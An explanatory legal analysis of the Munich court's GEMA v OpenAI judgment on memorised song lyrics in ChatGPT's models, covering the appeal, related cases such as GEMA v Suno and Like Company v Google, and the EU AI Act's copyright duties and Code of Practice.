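# GEMA v OpenAI and the EU AI Act's copyright duties

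## The lawsuit over nine song lyrics and what the Munich court decided

In GEMA v OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht München I, or LG München I) held on 11 November 2025 that GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two of the language models behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, contained unlawful copies of nine German song lyrics. It also held that OpenAI infringed copyright again when ChatGPT gave those lyrics to users. OpenAI has appealed this first-instance judgment. Bavaria's law database carries the full text (case number 42 O 14139/24) as LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025).

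GEMA is a German collecting society that licenses music and collects fees on behalf of many authors and publishers. It has more than 100,000 members, according to Vanguard's *OpenAI loses copyright case in Germany over use of lyrics* (2025). It sued on 13 November 2024, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *GEMA v OpenAI*, one week after its lawyers sent a warning letter (para. 33). The law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, identifies the defendants as the American company OpenAI LLC and its subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Ltd. The American company offered ChatGPT in Europe from its launch on 30 November 2022 until the Irish one took over on 14 December 2023 (para. 3).

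The nine lyrics are Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Bochum" and "Männer", Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", Jan Vetter's "Junge", three songs by Rolf Zuckowski ("Es schneit", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist") and "36 Grad", which has four authors (para. 5). In late 2024 the lyricists signed agreements giving GEMA exclusive rights over the use of these lyrics in AI systems, so it could sue largely in its own name (paras 148–152).

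### The copyright law behind the case

Article 2 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive and section 16 of the German Copyright Act give the rightholder the exclusive right of reproduction, which covers copying a work in whole or in part and in any form. German courts look for a physical fixation of the work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly (para. 180). A vinyl record qualifies even though it can't be heard without a player.

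Text and data mining (TDM) is the automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Because this usually involves copying, the TDM exception in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive (section 44b of the German Copyright Act) allows people to copy lawfully accessible works for TDM without paying the author. Rightholders can exclude a work from the exception by reserving their rights in it (the opt-out).

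The Munich court applied only copyright law, not the EU's AI Act. The Act separately requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of their training content. Providers are the companies that develop models able to perform a wide range of tasks and place them on the EU market.

### The evidence

GEMA could not inspect the models. Its evidence was a large set of screenshots and one undisputed fact, that the nine lyrics were in OpenAI's training data (paras 12 and 172).

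A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters. To answer a prompt, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete (paras 15–22). The selection is usually partly random. A model has memorised a training text if its parameters retain the text in such a way that the model can produce it again, exactly or nearly so. GEMA argued that for a memorised text the probability of each correct next token is often close to 100%, so the model produces much the same text every time despite the randomness (para. 40). OpenAI replied that its models store no training data, only relationships and patterns learned from the data as a whole, and that the probabilities for a particular sequence arise only when a user's prompt starts the calculation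 (paras 76–78).

GEMA's lawyers used simple prompts in German, asking for the text of a song by its title, for its author, for the chorus, and then for the first and second verses (para. 27). Some chats used the ordinary chatbot with GPT-4, and others used custom agents based on GPT-4o. For the custom agents, the lawyers had switched off web search and written a standing instruction describing the agent as an expert that knows all song lyrics and can reproduce them correctly and completely (para. 29).

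OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked the outputs by trying prompts repeatedly and by the way it set up the agents (para. 88). To show what users can extract by steering the chatbot, OpenAI submitted a riddle in thirteen parts, each with a one-word answer: a synonym for "without breath", six times six, the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup. Together, the answers formed two lines from the chorus of "Atemlos" and two from "36 Grad". The court thought this example helped GEMA, if anything, because GEMA had not needed such steering (paras 173–174). The court did not separately address the agents' standing instruction, but this gap is modest because part of the evidence came from the ordinary chatbot.

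None of the outputs matched the original lyrics in full. For five songs ("Atemlos", "Bochum", "Junge", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist"), the overlap was so large that the court saw no room for doubt (para. 244). For the other four, the output combined a word-for-word passage with invented text. The shortest passage was the 15-word opening of "Männer", and the longest was the first verse and chorus of "Über den Wolken" (paras 245–256).

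"36 Grad" shows how the court handled such mixed results. The chatbot correctly gave all four lines of the chorus when asked, but then made up the first verse when the user requested it. OpenAI wanted the court to judge each answer separately and doubted that a fragment deserved protection (para. 104). The court treated the two answers as a single output and found that the 25-word chorus was an original creation in its own right, pointing to its rhymed couplets, repeated line opening, treatment of summer heat as a pleasure and reversal of a stock phrase about life. The invented verse did not make the chorus less recognisable (paras 245–247). Under the case law the court relied on, recognisable original elements are enough for infringement, even if the rest of the text differs (para. 243).

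The court ruled out the possibility that the model had produced these words by chance, because the lyrics were too long and complex (para. 175). It also relied on computer science research, including *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2021), which had shown that users can extract training texts from such models (para. 169). The length argument is strong for the near-complete songs but weaker for the 15 words of "Männer". Still, a model asked for a named song is very unlikely to produce its opening lines by chance, and GEMA had further outputs for all nine songs from similar prompts, some of which had asked for guitar chords (para. 190).

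### Building the corpus, training the model, producing outputs

Following an earlier Hamburg judgment, LG München I divided the life of a model into three phases (para. 166).

First, the developer gathers texts and converts them into a machine-readable format. The court held that the TDM exception in principle covers the reproduction this involves. Such copies only prepare an analysis that extracts bare information, which copyright does not protect, so the author's interest in exploiting the work remains untouched (paras 194–196). On this point the court sided with OpenAI and rejected the view that the exception has nothing to do with AI training, noting that the German legislature had expressly mentioned machine learning when it passed section 44b (para. 199). But GEMA had not challenged these copies (para. 200), so the court did not have to decide whether OpenAI had assembled its corpus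 lawfully.

The parties disputed the second phase, training. OpenAI argued that nobody can identify a set of data in the model that embodies a given lyric, and that this separates language models from every earlier storage technology (para. 96). The court considered this irrelevant because EU law covers copies "in any form". An MP3 file is still a copy even though it discards much of the recording, and some JPEG files scatter the information about a picture across the whole file (paras 183–184). The court found it sufficient that the model can use what it derived from training to generate probable token sequences that recognisably reproduce the lyrics. It did not need to decide how memorisation works in detail (para. 186). A user with a screen and a simple prompt can make the lyrics perceptible, which satisfied the second half of the German test (para. 189). The court therefore found that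 the model contained a reproduction, although legal scholars disagree about whether this is the right way to see a trained model.

The TDM exception did not cover that reproduction. The exception applies to copies made for the purpose of TDM, and a lyric retained in the parameters serves no further analysis. OpenAI itself had described such retention as unintended (paras 206 and 211). The court also refused to extend the exception by analogy, because authors receive no payment under it and the legislature had accepted this on the assumption that the harm to them would be minimal (para. 208). More broadly, the court concluded that if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception does not cover training on copyrighted works (para. 209).

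The court wrote that the TDM exception does in principle apply to training models, but not to copies that remain in the model (para. 193). Training that only extracts information about grammar, vocabulary and meaning would still count as TDM (para. 202). Summaries tend to make the ruling on this phase sound broader than it is. In the Council of Europe's legal newsletter, Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, writes that the exception "did not apply to the process of training the model itself", and the editorial headnote to the judgment is similar.

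In the third phase, which the parties also disputed, the finished model answers prompts. The court again found reproduction, because each output creates a copy in the working memory of the user's device and another on the servers where OpenAI keeps the chat history (para. 274). It found a second infringement, making the lyrics available to the public, because anyone with an internet connection could call them up at any time (paras 258–272). The court rejected the TDM exception because OpenAI had not explained how showing a lyric to a user could serve data analysis, and because the exception does not cover making works available in any case (paras 282–283). It also rejected OpenAI's reliance on the exceptions for quotation, pastiche and private copying (paras 284–289).

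### Why OpenAI was liable and the users were not

OpenAI argued that the user makes the copy, since the user's prompt determines the content and starts the process (para. 106). German law treats whoever technically produces a copy as its maker, and it borrows the criminal law idea of control over the act. LG München I found that OpenAI had that control, since it had trained the models on the lyrics, designed their architecture and operated them. A prompt that merely asks for a song's lyrics supplies none of the content (paras 276–277).

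The court compared OpenAI with online recording services, where the customer counts as the one who makes the copy, and with hosting platforms, which carry material that other people upload. Neither comparison helped OpenAI, because it was responsible for what its models contained (paras 264 and 278). However, control may pass to a user who provokes an output. The riddle is presumably such a case, but the court did not say how much a user must steer the model before control passes.

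The court found OpenAI at least negligent. The company had known about memorisation since 2021, when one of its employees co-authored the Carlini paper (para. 232).

### The opt-out that nobody ruled on

GEMA changed its standard contract with members in May 2022 to obtain the power to declare an opt-out, published a reservation on its website, and wrote to OpenAI's parent company about it in December 2023 (paras 7 and 32). OpenAI answered that GEMA lacked the authority to declare an opt-out, that the notice in the website's legal information dated only from 2024, and that it was not machine-readable. It also said that its own data collection had respected robots.txt, the file that sets out which parts of a website automated crawlers may visit (paras 85 and 100). GEMA countered that robots.txt can block pages or directories but cannot reserve rights in a particular work, which may appear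 on many sites the author does not run (para. 56).

The court decided none of this, because an opt-out matters only where the TDM exception would otherwise permit the copying, and the court had already held that the exception covered neither the copies in the models nor the outputs. A songwriter who had never opted out would therefore have won on the same reasoning. The validity of an opt-out is relevant to the first phase, the creation of the corpus, which GEMA had left out of its suit.

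### The orders and the dismissed claim

The court ordered both companies to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in their language models and to stop reproducing them or making them available in chatbot outputs. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000. The companies must also tell GEMA how extensively they used the lyrics and what they earned from that use. The court declared them liable for damages but did not set an amount, because GEMA needs this information to calculate it (paras 293–294).

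OpenAI had asked for at least six months to adapt and warned that it might have to shut down its service in Germany (paras 112–113). The court gave it no grace period. OpenAI itself said that training a new model takes six months, and it had known of the complaint for more than a year before the judgment (para. 229). It could also take a licence (para. 228). GEMA can enforce the ban on both kinds of copying before the appeal ends if it puts up security of €200,000 for each.

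GEMA lost one claim, that the chatbot had violated the lyricists' personality rights by presenting garbled texts as theirs. For "36 Grad" and "Junge", the claim failed on the facts because the chatbot had named the bands and not the writers (para. 303). For the other songs, the court held that this right protects people whose names are put on somebody else's work, and the outputs were still altered versions of the lyricists' own. It also found that any harm was limited to their professional lives and was not serious enough to support the claim (paras 305–306).

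GEMA, which went on to win, asked the court to suspend the case and refer questions to the Court of Justice of the EU. A first-instance court can choose whether to do so, and this one declined because it had no doubts about the meaning of reproduction and thought the facts lay clearly outside the TDM exception (paras 310–311). A Hungarian court had already referred a case on AI and copyright, C-250/25. GEMA complained that the questions in that case described the technology imprecisely, but the Munich judges trusted the Court of Justice to understand the core of the problem anyway (para. 312). The judges' certainty about the law fits poorly with their earlier passage on negligence, where they accepted that no supreme court had settled the scope of either the reproduction right or the TDM exceptions, and that no view clearly prevailed (para. 233).

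### The appeal

OpenAI filed its appeal in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). The case is now before the Munich Higher Regional Court, and Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's law database, lists it as 6 U 3662/25 e with no decision date. The legal news service MLex expects memorisation to be the main issue, judging by the title of its article *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*. The appeal judges could refer that issue to the Court of Justice, as GEMA asked the first court to do in June 2025 (para. 309).

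The appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de. The report covered a second ruling for GEMA by the same court, also not yet final, in a case over the AI music generator Suno. As of December 2026, there is no sign of a decision on the OpenAI appeal. OpenAI estimated that it would take about 18 months to reach the appeal hearing (para. 314), which would be roughly spring 2027.

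## Is a trained model a copy? Three readings of the judgment

Few commentators dispute that ChatGPT gave its users protected lyrics, but they disagree about the court's other finding, that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained copies of those lyrics before anyone typed a prompt. Infringement in the model itself is more expensive for a provider to fix. A filter that stops the chatbot from printing lyrics is enough if only outputs can infringe, but if the parameters themselves hold a copy, the provider has to retrain the model, remove the text from it in some other way or take a licence.

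### What GEMA, Open Future and the critics take from the judgment

GEMA's argument begins with causation. German law accepts that two people can independently create the same work (a *Doppelschöpfung*, or double creation), in which case neither has copied the other. GEMA told the court that ChatGPT's outputs were not double creations because they rest "causally on training with the corresponding works and their memorization" (quoted in English in Paul Keller's *Memory is Fragile. Garbage Lasts Forever*, 2025).

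A memorised lyric is a copy, only the rightholder may authorise copies, and no exception applies, so the provider needs a licence. A collecting society can argue for a much broader licence by relying on the court's remark that the TDM exception does not cover training on copyrighted works if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology (para. 209). No provider can be sure in advance which songs a model will memorise, so the safe course would be to license the whole repertoire. The copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz, on his blog TechnoLlama, paraphrases the suit's message as "Pay us licensing fees for training, or else."

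Keller, who writes for the think tank Open Future, reads the same judgment as good news for AI training. He says it "actually reaffirms" that the TDM exception permits training, "provided the training doesn't lead to memorization". Developers then have to show that their models are "nothing more than abstract mathematical representations of digitized human knowledge". He hopes they can but doubts they will meet a lawyer's standard of proof. He also wants an agreed minimum below which a retained fragment does not count, because many people could have memorised 15 words of a song as teenagers.

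GEMA and Open Future disagree less than it seems, since both treat memorised text as a copy that the exception does not cover. They differ largely on a factual question, whether developers can train a useful model that memorises nothing protected. If they can't, the permission to train that Open Future finds in the judgment has little practical use. Both also rely on passages that the court did not need for its result: its approval of corpus copies, which GEMA had not challenged, and its remark about unpreventable memorisation, which applies far beyond the nine songs in the case.

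The critics reject the premise that GEMA and Open Future share. *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a two-part post on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog, makes their case most fully. It traces where copies of a text exist during a model's life. The developer stores ordinary copies on disk while collecting and cleaning the data, and training makes further, temporary copies in memory. The developer can then delete the corpus, leaving a very large set of numbers, which the post calls a "compressed statistical representation of patterns in the data". Copyright protects an author's expression but not ideas, facts or techniques, and the post argues that the numbers belong with the facts and techniques.

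On the same account, memorisation is a defect that engineers work to reduce. Researchers have found that models memorise a small subset of their training data, mostly texts that appear many times. GEMA's screenshots would then show that "this model still overfits badly on a small class of highly repeated lyrics". (A model overfits when it learns particular examples instead of general patterns.) In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post for the copyright blog IPKat, Jakub Wyczik similarly accuses the court of mistaking an incidental effect of training for copying.

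Guadamuz only partly fits this camp, despite his scepticism about the case. He dislikes the court's talk of "storage", but he accepts that a reproduction took place, "albeit at a minimal level", and he calls the line between copies needed for analysis and memorised copies "a good line to draw". He objects to the remark in paragraph 209, which he reads as assuming that models always memorise. He would draw the line at outputs, since only an output can show that a model has memorised anything. He has since co-written a Google-funded study of the EU case Like Company v Google, in which Google is the defendant (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026, in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*).

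The critics sometimes attack a broader ruling than the one the court gave. The judges refused the TDM exception only for what stays in the model, but the Wolters Kluwer post describes them as rejecting it because generative models "permanently memorise" lyrics. The orders concern nine lyrics and contain none of the "blanket bans on training" that the post warns against.

### Can probability values fix a song?

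The critics argue on technical grounds that parameters contain no text, only numbers from which the model computes probabilities. Whether such numbers can fix a song depends on how heavily the probabilities are concentrated on particular words.

A language model's probability of producing a given text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens before it:

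P(text | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

If a model gives each correct token of a 35-token chorus a probability of 50% and samples from those probabilities, it will produce the whole chorus about once in 34 billion attempts. At 99% per token, it will do so about 70% of the time. In the second case, the parameters single out one text from an enormous number of alternatives, and it seems that a stored file would add only reliability. These figures are illustrative because GEMA had no access to the models to measure the real ones.

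*AI Memorisation Reconsidered*, an article on the law site MediaLaws, reads the judgment as holding that the "mere possibility" of reproducing a work from the model is enough (paras 188–189). The same arithmetic shows that this can't be right if taken literally. A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability above zero, so a model that had never seen "Atemlos" could in principle output it. Wyczik has this sort of breadth in mind when he objects that the court found infringement without any physical copy in the model. The finding is easier to defend on its facts, because simple prompts produced recognisable lyrics. But the court never said how probable a text must be, or how much effort a user may spend extracting it, before the model counts as holding a copy. Keller's call for a minimum fragment length addresses part of this gap.

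The court's own examples of copies, MP3 and JPEG files, use lossy compression, which discards detail. Describing a model as lossy compression therefore helps the critics less than they suppose. OpenAI's better argument was that no identifiable set of parameters corresponds to one lyric the way an MP3 file corresponds to one recording. The court replied that the form of a copy is irrelevant. That is a fair reading of the directive's wording, although legislators in 2001 were almost certainly not thinking of language models.

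The Wolters Kluwer post argues that nobody can recover the lyrics of "Atemlos" from the parameters, "except in those pathological pockets of memorisation". The post is probably right about parameters in general, but the nine songs in GEMA's suit fall within that exception. The EU case law the post cites does not support its argument either. Under *Infopaq*, 11 words can be protected if they express the author's own intellectual creation, and the *Pelham* rule that taking a fragment does not infringe if the result is unrecognisable does not help, because users who asked for these songs got recognisable lines.

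In GEMA v Suno (case 42 O 763/25), decided on 31 July 2026, the same Munich chamber again found copies in a model, this time of six musical works. According to Conventus Law, the chamber held that a model memorises a work when its parameters contain at least part of the work's content, beyond the patterns and correlations a model normally extracts (para. 243). The copy need not be exact, because audio models discard detail by design. The test is what the model takes from the work, regardless of the amount.

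Conventus Law reads this as relaxing the OpenAI judgment, which had described the lyrics as taken over "completely". The newer test fits the evidence in the OpenAI case better, since the output for four of the nine songs mixed a genuine passage with invented text. It also makes Keller's threshold harder to set, because a test of what was taken from a work gives developers no number to measure against. The same chamber decided both cases, so their agreement adds little independent support.

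In Getty Images v Stability AI (2025), by contrast, the English judge Joanna Smith held that an image model's weights (parameters) were the product of learned statistical patterns and not an infringing copy of its training pictures. MediaLaws cautions against treating the two decisions as direct opposites, because the English court applied a different statutory concept and focused on the legal nature of the model, whereas GEMA had shown that particular works appeared in the model's output.

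### Does getting the text out prove that the model held it?

Legal scholars had argued about this inference before the Munich judges drew it. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), as MediaLaws summarises them, treat memorisation as a property of the model. If someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a training text by querying the model, they argue, something equivalent to a copy is already in the parameters, whether or not the user meant to extract it. Larroyed (2025) replies that lawyers have borrowed the word "memorisation" too uncritically from computer science. In her analysis, a model holds the result of optimisation and correlation, and saying that it "contains" a work implies without justification that the work is stored like a file in a machine.

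Larroyed's warning is a good one, but the Munich finding can hold without the picture. A user who types a song's title supplies a few words, and the chatbot returns a chorus of 25 words in the right order. With web search off and chance ruled out, the missing information can only have come from the parameters. That conclusion holds even if no one can locate the lyric in the model or say how the model stores it.

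The Wolters Kluwer post objects to GEMA's evidence from lyrics-expert agents, which its lawyers ran under several accounts. An ordinary user would rarely do this, which affects how much harm the model causes and perhaps who should be responsible for its output. But the instruction to the agents contained no lyrics, so it can't have been the source of the lyrics. The post also acknowledges that GPT-4 sometimes produced long stretches of lyrics without such an agent.

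The New York Times' American lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft is a harder case, though the post treats it as the same kind of evidence. The prompts there often gave the model several paragraphs of an article before asking it to continue, so they supplied much of the context. A long, distinctive continuation can still reveal memorisation, but a user who already has half the article has less need to use the model to read it.

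Suno also argued that its model lacked the capacity to store its training data. According to Conventus Law, the chamber was not persuaded, because GEMA had claimed only that the model stored six works, and research links retention to how often a work appears in the training set. A model far too small to hold its whole corpus can still hold a few hit songs that have been copied thousands of times online. The capacity objection therefore rebuts only the claim that a model stores all its training data, and neither judgment relied on that claim.

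A model that refuses to output the lyrics may still contain them. Guadamuz and the Wolters Kluwer post both report that ChatGPT refused to give the lyrics when tested after the judgment. According to the post, it would not translate the passages of the judgment that quote them either. OpenAI may have removed the songs from the model, or it may only have trained the chatbot to decline or added a filter, and outsiders cannot tell which. The difference would hardly matter if outputs were the dividing line, as Guadamuz proposes, because a model that never prints the lyrics would not infringe. But the Munich orders also require OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in the model. GEMA would probably struggle to prove a breach of that requirement without access to the parameters or a way around any filter.

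### Can a memorised lyric serve text and data mining?

If the model does hold a copy, the TDM exception could still permit it for data mining, but the Munich judges denied that the copy served that purpose. Even if it did, Article 4 lets a developer keep copies only as long as the mining requires.

OpenAI was in a weak position to answer the judges. It had called memorisation unintended, so it could hardly argue that it kept the lyrics in order to analyse them. If it had argued instead that a model must memorise some texts to be useful, it would have been describing a service that delivers texts, which is no longer data mining.

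A more promising defence is that memorisation is a side effect of a permitted activity. The legislature allowed text and data mining (TDM), which includes machine learning, and machine learning involves some memorisation. An exception that fails whenever memorisation occurs would therefore not protect the activity it was meant to allow. Wyczik argues along these lines that the court undermined the purpose of the TDM exception.

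The force of this argument depends on what a provider loses when its model memorises a song. If it loses the exception only for that song, training on everything else stays lawful and the provider has only that song to deal with. If it loses the exception for the whole training run, no large provider could rely on the exception. The court supports the narrower reading when it says that the exception covers training but not the copies that remain (para. 193), and its orders cover only nine lyrics. Paragraph 209 supports the wider reading because it refers to training on copyrighted works in general. The narrower reading seems better, because GEMA neither asked for nor obtained a ban on training, but an appeal court could usefully confirm it.

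The condition in paragraph 209 also makes the legal outcome depend on how a model is engineered. By the court's logic, a model that cannot reproduce a work contains no copy of it. MediaLaws describes three ways to reduce memorisation. Developers can remove duplicate texts before training, since repetition strongly predicts memorisation (Lee and colleagues, 2022). During training, they can leave random tokens out of the predictions the model learns to make, so that it never learns a complete sequence (Hans and colleagues, 2024). After training, they can try to erase particular texts from the parameters, which is called machine unlearning (Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2024). These methods make verbatim output less likely but may not eliminate it, and famous lyrics are difficult cases because so many websites quote them.

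The second part of *Copyright in Formaldehyde* proposes a different test, which would permit any technical copy that is "integral to a non-substitutive analytic process", meaning a process whose results do not replace the original work. This test would protect nearly all training, but it is less clear that it would protect a memorised lyric, which contributes little to the analysis and can replace a visit to a lyrics site. The paper accepts that a model which systematically produced full lyrics in response to everyday prompts would be a classic case of substitution, but argues that the harm is slight because anyone can find these lyrics with a search engine. That may be a reason to award GEMA modest damages, but not to treat the retained lyric as data mining.

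### The Advocate General's opinion

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the first EU-level view on 3 November 2026 in his opinion on Like Company v Google (C-250/25), the Hungarian case that the Munich judges had declined to wait for. Like Company runs Hungarian news sites and complains that Google used its articles to train Gemini and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. Szpunar's opinion advises the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) but does not bind it.

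Advocate General Szpunar considers the two questions about training inadmissible, according to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and the press publishers' right covers only "online use" of a press publication, which does not include training. He answered the questions anyway for completeness, and took the view that the TDM exception generally permits using protected works for training. He warns at the start of the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

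This is good support for Open Future against anyone who says the exception has nothing to do with AI training. It gives the critics less support, because the Munich judges had also accepted that the exception covers training in principle, so a general rule in favour of training does not contradict them. The opinion considers the trained model separately from the training process, but the CJEU press release does not report a conclusion on whether a memorised text in the finished model is a copy, or whether the exception would excuse it.

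*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), a report on a German technology site, lists two limits that the Advocate General places on training. Developers must respect opt-outs, and they must have lawful access to the works, so they may not collect them from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites or circumvent technical protection measures. The second limit would have counted against Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the Munich chamber found Suno had no lawful access because it had taken the songs from YouTube by circumventing download restrictions. A provider that obtains its data this way falls outside the exception even if its model memorises nothing.

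On outputs, the opinion partly supports both sides. It concerns answers that Gemini builds from web pages it fetches when asked a question, so memorisation plays no part. Apart from cases of unlawful access, an answer infringes the press publisher's reproduction right only if it recognisably reuses the article's wording to the point where the reader no longer needs the original, according to the CJEU. That is close to the substitution test the critics want, and harder to meet than the Munich test, under which recognisable fragments were enough. But a press publisher's right protects investment, and may not be a reliable guide to an author's right. The Advocate General would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has failed to take credible and effective measures against them, whereas the Wolters Kluwer post would put primary responsibility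 on the user.

The judges have begun deliberating, and Cornelißen reported no date for a judgment. If they follow the advice on admissibility, they do not have to rule on training. The Munich Higher Regional Court would then have to answer the memorisation question itself or send it to Luxembourg in a new reference, this time with undisputed evidence that the works were in the training data.

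## What the judgment means for the AI Act's copyright policy, training-data summary and Code of Practice

The Munich judges applied only copyright law, but OpenAI is also subject to the AI Act, under which the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. The Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of their training data, but it has no rule on whether a model may contain a song lyric. Whether a finding of memorisation also shows a breach of the Act depends mostly on how much the Act requires of the copyright policy.

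### The two duties

Article 53(1)(c) requires each provider to have a policy for complying with EU law on copyright and related rights (European Commission, *Article 53*). In particular, the policy must identify and respect opt-outs, including through state-of-the-art technology. Article 53(1)(d) requires each provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, but not from these two.

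Four of the AI Act's recitals deal with copyright. Recitals are explanatory passages that precede a law's articles and guide their interpretation. Recital 105 restates the rule that using protected content requires permission unless an exception applies. Recital 106 concerns training outside the EU. Recital 107 says the training-data summary should be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, so that rightholders can enforce their rights. Recital 108 says the AI Office should check that providers have fulfilled their duties without assessing the training data work by work, and that the Act does not affect the enforcement of copyright law.

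Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law as a whole and mentions opt-outs only as a particular case. This breadth matters for memorisation, because GEMA won without the court ruling on any opt-out. Lawyers often treat the policy more narrowly, as an opt-out policy. CMS's *The AI Act and IP rights*, for example, says that the policy should demonstrate how the provider will respect reservations of rights.

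The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published in July 2025, requires little detail and does not require providers to list individual works. A provider describes the model and the approximate size of its training data, then lists its sources by type: public datasets, datasets obtained from third parties, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. It also names the large public datasets. For scraped websites, it lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content scraped. Smaller companies may instead list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The final part covers data processing, including steps taken to respect opt-outs.

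### What the Code of Practice adds

Providers may rely on the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance, and those that stay outside it must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. The Code's copyright chapter contains five measures:

- **Policy.** The provider writes its copyright policy in a single document, keeps it up to date, implements it and assigns responsibility for it within the company. The Code encourages providers to publish a summary of the policy but does not oblige them to.
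- **Lawful access.** The provider's web crawlers may not circumvent paywalls or other effective technical protections, and must exclude websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent commercial-scale infringers.
- **Opt-outs.** The crawlers must follow robots.txt and respect other suitable machine-readable reservations.
- **Infringing outputs.** The provider adopts appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training content, and prohibits infringing uses in its terms.
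- **Complaints.** The provider names a contact for rightholders and deals with substantiated complaints that it has broken these commitments.

None of the five mentions copies inside the model. The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, came closer, asking for reasonable efforts to stop a model from memorising copyrighted content to the extent that it repeatedly produced infringing outputs. The final text deals only with the outputs. So four months before the Munich judgment, the drafters had chosen the dividing line that Guadamuz and other critics of the judgment prefer.

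OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025, as did Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon and Mistral. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the copyright duties.

### Dates, fines and the position of GPT-4

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 (Clifford Chance, *EU AI Act*, 2025), and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently.

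The Digital Omnibus on AI, the EU's 2026 package of amendments to the Act, did not move these dates. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no change to Article 53, and IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53* reports that legislators kept the timetable for general-purpose models despite industry requests for more time. The piece wrongly gives 2 August 2026 as the deadline for the copyright duties, when it is the date enforcement starts.

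Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance (Article 111(3)). OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, so both qualify. When the Munich court ruled in November 2025, OpenAI could not yet have breached Article 53 over either model, whatever their parameters contained. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off, so the grace period does not cover it or OpenAI's later models.

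The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models ease the transition further. Providers of older models need not retrain them or make them unlearn material where this is impossible for past actions, or where the necessary information is missing or disproportionately hard to retrieve. They must disclose and justify such gaps. The Munich court, by contrast, ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models and gave it no time to adapt. OpenAI could therefore satisfy the AI Act by disclosing and justifying the gaps and still be in breach of the court's order.

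### Does memorisation show a breach of the Act?

Some lawyers think the judgment raises the standard under the Act. The law firm William Fry sees "a high compliance threshold" that is particularly relevant to Article 53, and expects that developers will have to keep records of their datasets and show that they hold licences. Keeping records is a sensible precaution, but Article 53 does not require developers to hold licences. William Fry also reads the judgment as suggesting that any unlicensed training is a reproduction in the EU, even if the model never repeats a work. That reading goes well beyond what the court held.

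A better argument for the demanding view rests on the text of the Act. The policy must aim at compliance with EU copyright law, which includes the reproduction right. If a memorised lyric is a reproduction, then a provider can infringe through memorisation, and developers have known about memorisation since at least 2021. A policy that covers crawling and outputs but not memorisation in the model would therefore be incomplete.

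The opposing view also relies on the Act's text, which requires a provider to put a policy in place. Companies with serious policies still sometimes break the law. Recital 108 supports this view too. Under it, the AI Office does not examine training data work by work, so it can hardly guarantee that no work has been memorised. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of copyright scholars, had already asked for clarification of how enforcement differs between the AI Act and the 2019 copyright directive. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) also notes that the Act's definitions, including "training data", have no express bearing on intellectual property law.

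The Suno judgment also supports this separation. Suno argued that complying with the AI Act justified its use of the songs. According to Conventus Law, the Munich chamber replied that the two kinds of compliance are strictly separate (paras 300–303). Article 53(1)(c) refers to copyright law without defining its scope, and the summary exists to help rightholders enforce their rights, not to replace licences. The court also quoted the Code's own statement that adherence to it "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright". It did not have to decide whether a copyright infringement proves a breach of the Act. But if the two kinds of compliance are separate, it would be odd for an infringement to prove a breach automatically.

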